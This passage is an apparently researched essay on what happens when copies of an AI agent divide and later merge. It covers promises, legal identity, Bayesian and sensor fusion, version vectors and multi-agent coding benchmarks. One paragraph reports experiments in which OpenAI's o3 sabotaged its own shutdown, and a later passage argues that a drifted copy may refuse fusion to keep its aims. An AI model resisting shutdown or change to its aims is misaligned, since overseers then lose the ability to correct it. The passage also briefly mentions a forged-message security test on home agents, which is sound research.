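| Context, the text processed so far | Earlier text can pass a plan on to later steps | Shared only up to the split |
| A memory store | Those who can read it have common information and can make common plans | No longer shared if only one copy can reach it |
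| Reward during training | Training encourages outputs that earn a reward together to work together | Unchanged unless the copies train separately |
| Goals | Penalties deter only those whose goals they affect | Shared until the copies drift |

Two copies can therefore be the same AI to someone looking for collusion and different AIs to someone asking what each of them knew.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law should count AIs by their goals. They distinguish *thin identity*, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from *thick identity*, which picks out the set of AIs that pursue one coherent set of goals. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity matters. If the authorities punish Anna whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment doesn't deter Betty. But if each twin is content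 as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only the culprit also fails, because the other can carry on for both, and Anna may even confess to what Betty did. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

Selfish copies, like those in the prisoner's dilemma, resemble the first pair of twins. East and West are more like the second pair, because a fine that either one pays out of the fund hurts both.

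Some evidence suggests that AI models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. Arbel and his co-authors cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and his co-authors take this to suggest that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. But the instructions also made the shutdown sound permanent, which may have had an effect of its own.

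Working out which AIs share goals is difficult, because they can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish within minutes, and because nobody can reliably read their goals from their weights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore propose the *A-corp*, a legal entity owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the A-corp's money and computing power. A-corps that chose badly would run out of both. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each come to act like one agent.

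This would help outsiders who deal with separated copies. If East and West both held the certificate, an applicant would have a valid contract with the A-corp whichever office signed it. The certificate alone wouldn't stop the offices from promising the same money twice, but the proposal lets managers grant narrower permissions, which could include a spending limit for each office. Competition among A-corps also can't do much within an afternoon, because a copy that drifted at two o'clock would still hold a valid certificate at three.

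### A promise made before the split

At 11 a.m. the agent promises an applicant, Adams, that she will have 30 by 5 p.m. At noon a broken cable cuts the link, before the agent has decided which office will pay. If the agent ceased to exist when it divided, the one who made the promise is gone, and Adams seems to have lost her claim because the link failed.

Parfit gets round this by suggesting that, just as one person can q-intend what another will do, there could be *q-promises*, which don't presuppose that the person who makes a promise is the one who must keep it. Both copies would then inherit the promise. On Lewis's view, both copies made the promise at eleven, when they shared one voice, so both would be bound by it. If the copies are one scattered person, that person owes the money and can pay it from either office. On all three views, Adams can ask either copy for the full 30, but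 she can't collect it twice. The law often treats a couple who sign for one loan the same way.

Other promises are harder to pass on. If a man promises to marry someone and then divides, two people inherit a promise that only one of them can keep. Schwitzgebel and Nelson raise a further problem about promises made during a gradual separation. When one of their robots speaks a promise, it is unclear whether that robot or the whole system has made it. If it is indeterminate how many persons there are, there may be no answer, and a careful listener would ask for a promise that explicitly binds them all.

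Suppose both offices pay Adams. She has 60 and should return 30, but neither copy has done anything wrong. Each owed her the money and could not see that the other was paying. If they had paid from separate funds, each should get 15 back.

If neither copy pays, each may say that it was relying on the other. This is a poor excuse, because each should expect the other to reason as it does and so to hold back too. Suppose that Adams would lose her home if neither paid, a loss of 300, and that a double payment costs the fund 30. Both should pay. They could reduce the average loss from 30 to about 27 if each independently paid with a probability of 91 per cent, but Adams would then have almost a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. If both hold back, each is to blame for the whole failure, not just half of it, because its payment alone would have prevented it.

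The agent may have been partly at fault that morning for making a promise without deciding who would keep it if the link failed. Nobody can now blame that agent without blaming its copies. They inherit what Parfit calls *q-responsibility*, which doesn't obviously shrink when two people inherit it. Suppose the agent had committed a theft that deserved ten years in prison. Each copy would remember stealing and be as closely connected to the thief as an undivided thief would be to their earlier self. Each would therefore seem to deserve ten years, although that makes twenty years of punishment for one theft.

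West isn't responsible in this way for a theft that East commits at three o'clock, because what East did that afternoon isn't part of West's past. West may still have to admit that it would have done the same in East's place.

Time may weaken the claims on both copies. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argues that someone with only weak psychological connections to an earlier self may deserve less punishment for what that self did and be less bound by its promises. This is more convincing for punishment than for debts. If the copies lose contact for forty years and barely remember Adams, she is still 30 short, and she did nothing to weaken her claim. An undivided agent would have forgotten her just as quickly, so the split gives neither copy an extra excuse.

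## What happens when contact returns?

At five o'clock the link works again, and East and West can read each other's local histories. They now have different beliefs about the same questions, and both have spent money from one fund. If they have been apart long enough, they may also want different things. Sharing everything they know resolves their differences in belief, provided they combine those beliefs correctly, but it doesn't undo a payment or reconcile different aims.

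### Counting the morning twice

Suppose the agent is trying to find out whether a builder who repairs applicants' roofs is honest. It starts at even odds, and by noon the evidence has raised them to 4:1 in his favor. In the afternoon, East hears from a satisfied customer and moves to 12:1, while West hears a complaint and drops to 2:1.

East and West should not multiply their odds together, because both figures include the morning's evidence and multiplying would count it twice. The result, 24:1, would be right for two strangers who had each started at even odds and gathered all their evidence separately, but it is far too high for East and West. West's news was bad, so it should lower East's odds, but multiplying by West's 2:1 doubles them.

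Bayes' rule shows how to correct this. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the builder is honest than if he isn't. Let O be the odds at noon, and L₁ and L₂ the likelihood ratios of what East and West learned afterwards. Then:

- East's odds are O₁ = O × L₁
- West's odds are O₂ = O × L₂
- the odds on all the evidence are O × L₁ × L₂ = O₁ × O₂ / O.

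The copies should therefore multiply their odds and divide by the odds they shared at noon. This gives 12 × 2 / 4 = 6, or 6:1. East's news tripled the odds and West's halved them, so together they raise 4:1 to 6:1.

| | Odds that the builder is honest | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, at noon | 4:1 | 80% |
| East, at five | 12:1 | 92% |
| West, at five | 2:1 | 67% |
| Merged correctly | 6:1 | 86% |
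| Merged by multiplying | 24:1 | 96% |

*Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2022) derives the same correction for any number of agents and any unknown quantity θ. If M agents start from a shared distribution p(θ), one multiplies their M final distributions, divides by p(θ) to the power M − 1 and rescales the result to sum to one. For copies, p(θ) is what they believed at the split. The correction matters most when there are many agents or when the shared beliefs were strong. Ten copies that learn nothing after noon all stay at 4:1, but multiplying their odds without the correction gives more than a million to one.

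The third line of the derivation assumes that the two afternoons' evidence is independent given whether the builder is honest. The assumption fails if East and West spoke to the same customer. Each would move from 4:1 to 12:1, and the formula would give 12 × 12 / 4 = 36, or 36:1. But they have evidence from only one customer, so the odds should stay at 12:1. Copies are especially likely to ask the same person, since they tend to think of the same people to ask. They may also misjudge a witness in the same way, in which case their errors don't cancel.

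The copies could instead exchange only what they have learned since the split. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots do something similar by sending the differences between their new measurements and what they expected, rather than their full conclusions, because the differences are closer to independent. East would report "a satisfied customer, worth 3:1", and West could check whether it had heard from the same customer.

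Each merger also sets a new baseline. If East and West agree on 6:1 at five and lose contact again at six, they must divide by 6:1 at the next merger. If they still divided by 4:1, they would move to 9:1 even if they had learned nothing in between.

### When nobody knows what overlaps

East and West can make the correction because both remember noon. With more copies, the overlap is harder to trace. East may tell North about the satisfied customer. North may then pass this on to West as part of its own opinion, and West may later repeat it to East, who mistakes it for new evidence.

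Engineers who combine readings from many sensors often face this problem. *Distributed Fusion with Multi-Bernoulli Filter based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2016) credits a rule for removing common information to Chong, Mori and Chang, but notes that the common part is often hard to compute. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes self-driving vehicles that exchange estimates of where pedestrians and other cars are. So much information passes between vehicles, ground stations and satellites that it soon becomes impossible to track which sensor contributed what.

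*Covariance intersection* is a cautious way to combine such estimates. An estimate's variance P is its average squared error, and 1/P is its precision. If two estimates have independent errors, the precision of the best combination is the sum of theirs. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

The weights add up to one, so shared evidence counts only once. Suppose the common past gave each copy precision C. East then gained A and West gained B from separate evidence. The right total is C + A + B, but adding the copies' precisions gives 2C + A + B. Covariance intersection doesn't require knowing how large C is, and it gives C + ωA + (1 − ω)B, which counts the common past in full and each copy's later evidence in part.

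As Forsling and colleagues explain, the method never understates the uncertainty of the merged estimate if neither original estimate understated its own. But it can discard a lot of information. When the unknown is a single number, the method keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other. It does better when each copy is precise where the other is vague. Suppose East knows a car's north–south position with variance 1 and its east–west position with variance 9, and West has the same variances the other way around. Equal weights give a variance of 1.8 in each direction. That is twice the 0.9 that independent errors would allow, but the total variance is 3.6, compared with 10 for either copy alone.

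Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a smaller error for two estimates when their overlap is completely unknown. They also give an example with three estimates that suggests a better method may exist for larger groups.

For probabilities, the corresponding rule takes a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, East's odds of 12:1 and West's 2:1 merge to √24:1, or about 4.9:1. That is lower than the correct 6:1, but much closer to it than 24:1 is.

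### Changes made in ignorance

The copies can merge their beliefs by arithmetic because evidence doesn't get used up. To merge their records of what they did, they first have to find out which changes conflict, and they can't tell this from the time of each change. If East corrected a record at two and West changed it at three, West made the later change without having seen East's, so the two may still conflict.

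*Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (Parker, Popek and colleagues, 1983) addressed this problem for files stored at several sites. In its method, each file has a *version vector*, a list of how many changes each site has made to it. Suppose that at noon Adams's record carries the vector (3, 2), for three changes by East and two by West.

- If only East changes the record, East's version has (4, 2) and West's still has (3, 2). Every number in East's vector is at least as high, so East's version includes everything in West's and can replace it.
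- If both change it, East has (4, 2) and West has (3, 3). Each vector is higher in one place, so neither copy had seen the other's change.

Once the copies have settled the second case, the new version needs a vector at least as high as both copies' vectors in every place. If East writes it, East takes the higher number in each place and adds one for its own change, which gives (5, 3).

This method would also have caught the overspending that the copies' matching balances hid, because East and West each recorded a change of their own that was missing from the other's ledger.

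A version vector shows only that two changes were made separately. They may not conflict, for example if both copies corrected the same spelling mistake. It can also miss a conflict between records. If the offices kept a separate file for each applicant and no common ledger, East could pay Adams and West could pay Brown without either file showing a conflict, even if the payments together exceeded the fund. *Mutual Consistency*, a set of lecture slides on the method, also describes naming conflicts, in which two sites separately create files with the same name. If both offices create a file called "Brown" for different people, the files need to remain separate.

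The method also relies on knowing which copy made each change. In *Comments on "Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems"*, Ramarao (1987) argued that sites can't maintain version vectors if the network can regroup in arbitrary ways after a partition. Agents that can be duplicated have a related problem. If someone restores a second East from a backup and both call themselves East, each can make a different change and label it (4, 2). The vectors then match, so the conflict goes unnoticed.

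Records can diverge even when the link works. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-automation system with three AI agents. The agents used different models, so they were not copies of one another. They sent each other full task descriptions instead of pointing to one shared file, and the descriptions diverged within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment through the home's messaging system while its session on the chat service Telegram had no information about it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a shared record in Git, a program that tracks every change to a set of files and flags conflicts.

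The agents could also stop trusting the link. After the researchers sent forged messages to test the system, the agent in charge began refusing genuine commands on the same channel, and a person had to confirm them through Telegram. East would likewise need a way to check that the first message at five really comes from West.

### What merging can't undo

Once the copies have found a conflict, the simplest rule is to keep the latest change. Both end up with the same record, but one change is lost. If East corrected Adams's telephone number at two and West corrected her address at three, keeping West's whole record brings back the wrong number. If one copy's clock runs fast, its change can also be kept as the latest when it is actually older.

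Conflict-free replicated data types are designed so that no change gets lost. Merging them gives the same result whatever order the updates arrive in and however often the same update arrives. A list of applicants that only grows is an easy case, because the copies can keep every name that appears on either list.

Totals need more care, because if East reports that it has spent 80 and the message arrives twice, West must not add 160. Each copy can avoid this by keeping a separate running total for each office. When two reports differ on an office's total, the copy keeps the higher figure, and it adds the offices together only when it needs the overall total. Labeling each piece of evidence would similarly prevent double counting in the copies' beliefs.

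Removals are harder. If East strikes Adams off the list while West adds a note to her entry, someone has to decide beforehand whether the removal or the note should win. The data type can apply that decision automatically, but it can't check whether the decision was right.

A third approach, *compensation*, leaves both changes in the record and adds a new action to repair the damage. The three approaches give different results for the fund, which held 100 when each office paid out 80.

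| Approach | What the ledger shows | What the fund has |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change wins | One payment, 20 left | 60 short |
| Separate totals, merged | Two payments, 60 short | 60 short |
| Compensation with a gift of 60 | Two payments and a gift, nothing left | Nothing left, no debt |

The first approach is the worst here, because it makes the ledger consistent by hiding the debt. The second makes the ledger correct but doesn't undo the payments. Both applicants have their money, and the payments total 160 when only 100 was available. Only a further action can close the gap, such as finding a donor or asking an applicant to return part of the money.

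Even compensation may not restore what the agent wanted. An applicant may have spent the money on rent, and she could lose her home if the agent asks for it back. If East told someone a secret while West was promising to keep it, nothing can make that person forget it. Copies that expect to lose contact therefore have the most reason to postpone actions whose effects they can't repair.

The copies could also both make the repair, or each could leave it to the other. Now that they can talk, they only have to agree which of them will do it.

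### AI agents that edit the same code

Programmers often work separately and combine their changes later. Git can do this automatically when the changes affect different lines, and otherwise reports a conflict. But the merged program can be broken even when Git reports no conflict. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. One worker makes the program save a copy of each price it looks up and delete that copy whenever the existing update function changes the price. A second worker, who hasn't seen this change, adds a function that changes many prices at once. Each addition works alone, but together they can make the program report 100 after the price has fallen to 80, because the new function doesn't delete the saved copy.

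Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents avoid such failures. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 software libraries. Two agents started with the same code, and each had to add a different feature in its own workspace. They could exchange messages while they worked. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running the 2025 models GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

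Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but made no significant difference to success. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents kept to separate lines but never discussed which values their code should use. Planning early did help the agents avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29 per cent of runs in which they sent a plan in the first turn and in 52 per cent of the others.

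In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents knew about each other. They wrote two kinds of task. In "complementary" tasks, the agents' code had to work together, for example by using the same data format. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious solutions changed the same code in incompatible ways, although a single solution could satisfy both requests. The table shows the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

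| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both jobs | 62% | 86% |
| The second agent started from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |
| Separately, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Separately, aware of each other but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Separately, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Separately, asked to agree on each change before continuing | 22% | 71% |
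| Separately, with messages and the other agent's full instructions | 56% | 83% |

With so few tasks, the small differences between the middle rows may be due to chance. The researchers also ran three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in two coding programs, on all 155 tasks. Averaged over these six set-ups, agents that were unaware of each other succeeded on 19 per cent of contradictory tasks and agents with messages on 24 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for one agent. On complementary tasks, the figures were 53, 66 and 72 per cent.

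The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but they read their messages too late. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.8, they left about a third of their messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a sound design but still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other. When the agents had each other's full instructions, they succeeded in 61 per cent of the runs where they put one agent in charge of the disputed code, and in 29 per cent of the others.

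More sophisticated merging helped little. When pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the contradictory tasks unaware of each other, simply applying both sets of edits succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Git raised this to 14 per cent, and an AI model trained to resolve merge conflicts raised it to 16. Every task had a joint solution, but it usually required someone to rethink the code with both requests in mind. Software can still be reworked this way if nobody has used it yet, but East and West can't change payments that have already gone out.

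Xia and colleagues found that messages helped much more. They had an agent running GPT-5.5 write code that used existing functions while a scripted change altered those functions. The combined code failed in 97 per cent of 108 runs. When the agent received a short description of the change, 82 per cent of runs succeeded. But the description was complete and accurate, and the change was already finished. Agents working at the same time have to describe plans they may still revise.

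In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, and in the CooperBench results for each model, both agents ran the same model. They were not full copies like East and West, because they began with different instructions and had no shared memory of anyone dividing the work. Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks paired a single agent with a script. The low success rates show that running the same model isn't enough to make separate work fit together, but not how copies with a common plan would do.

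They also don't show how often such clashes happen in ordinary work, because the researchers chose or built tasks that required coordination. Xia and colleagues tested agents on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Combining the work caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. But the original programmers had already reviewed those changes and may have removed the clashes.

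### Merging aims

Two agents with different instructions can sometimes find code that satisfies both. Copies whose aims have drifted may have no such solution, and one may have to give something up. The most complete way of giving something up is what Parfit calls *fusion*, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. That person can seem to remember both lives, so no memories need to be lost.

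Desires and character are harder to combine. Parfit supposes that compatible desires coexist. If one person likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua, the resulting person will have both tastes and both plans. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel out. If one hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and no longer vote consistently for either party. The stronger of two opposed desires survives in a weaker form.

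The copies should merge their evidence before they merge their desires, because a disagreement about what to do may only reflect different information. Suppose East wants to stop paying the builder because it has seen proof of fraud, while West wants to keep paying him. If the two desires canceled out, the fused agent would have no preference about whether to pay a fraudster. But if East shows West the proof first, West will want to stop paying too.

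The common past also makes it unclear how strong a shared desire should be after fusion. Both copies inherited the wish to help applicants, and East has since developed an equally strong love of music. If fusion added the copies' desires together, helping applicants would matter twice as much as music, although neither copy had come to care more about helping. Counting the inherited desire once avoids this, just as dividing by the noon odds does for beliefs, but evidence determines the right answer for beliefs and nothing comparable determines how much a fused agent ought to want something.

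Would a drifted copy have reason to agree to fusion? Parfit accepts that some people would regard fusion as death, and finds this less absurd than regarding division as death, because the person who wakes up isn't wholly like either original. But he points out that many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics and desires. He thinks only the very self-satisfied would call such a change death. He adds that people could choose a fusion partner as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a trial. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly failure to survive, and that what matters in survival comes in degrees.

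Copies that have been apart for one afternoon would lose very little by fusing, because almost nothing would cancel out. The same is true of the man in the maths exam after ten minutes. A copy that fused after forty years apart might lose the convictions it cares about most. The comparison with welcome treatments is weaker in that case, because people usually seek treatment for traits they want to lose. A parent would refuse a pill that halved her love for her children, even if she knew she wouldn't mind afterwards. A copy that judges fusion by its present aims can refuse for the same reason.

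The copies could instead bargain, each keeping its own aims and accepting only a deal it prefers to no deal. Suppose that they disagree about whether the fund should buy a van and whether it should open on Sundays, and that we can measure the strength of their desires on a common scale.

| | Buying a van | Opening on Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| East | Wants it, strength 9 | Opposes it, strength 2 |
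| West | Opposes it, strength 3 | Wants it, strength 8 |

If fusion subtracts the weaker desire from the stronger, the fused agent wants both the van and Sunday opening, each with a strength of 6. Bargaining could lead to the same choices. East would accept Sunday opening in return for the van. East would then gain 9 − 2 = 7 and West would gain 8 − 3 = 5, each by its own measure.

The two methods give different results when one copy cares less about everything. If West wanted Sunday opening with a strength of only 1, the fused agent would buy the van and stay closed on Sundays. By West's present measure, that is a loss of 3. If both copies had to approve any change, West would do better to refuse fusion and wait for an offer that outweighs its loss from the van. Fusion on these terms also rewards fanaticism, because a copy could gain influence over the result by strengthening its desires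 beforehand.

Bargaining also has weaknesses. Each copy must trust the other to keep the deal, and compliance becomes harder to check if the link fails again. A copy that controls more of the money can also demand better terms, even if its aims are no closer to the original agent's. A fused agent has no partner who could break a deal, and if it later has to divide, its copies will start with the same aims.
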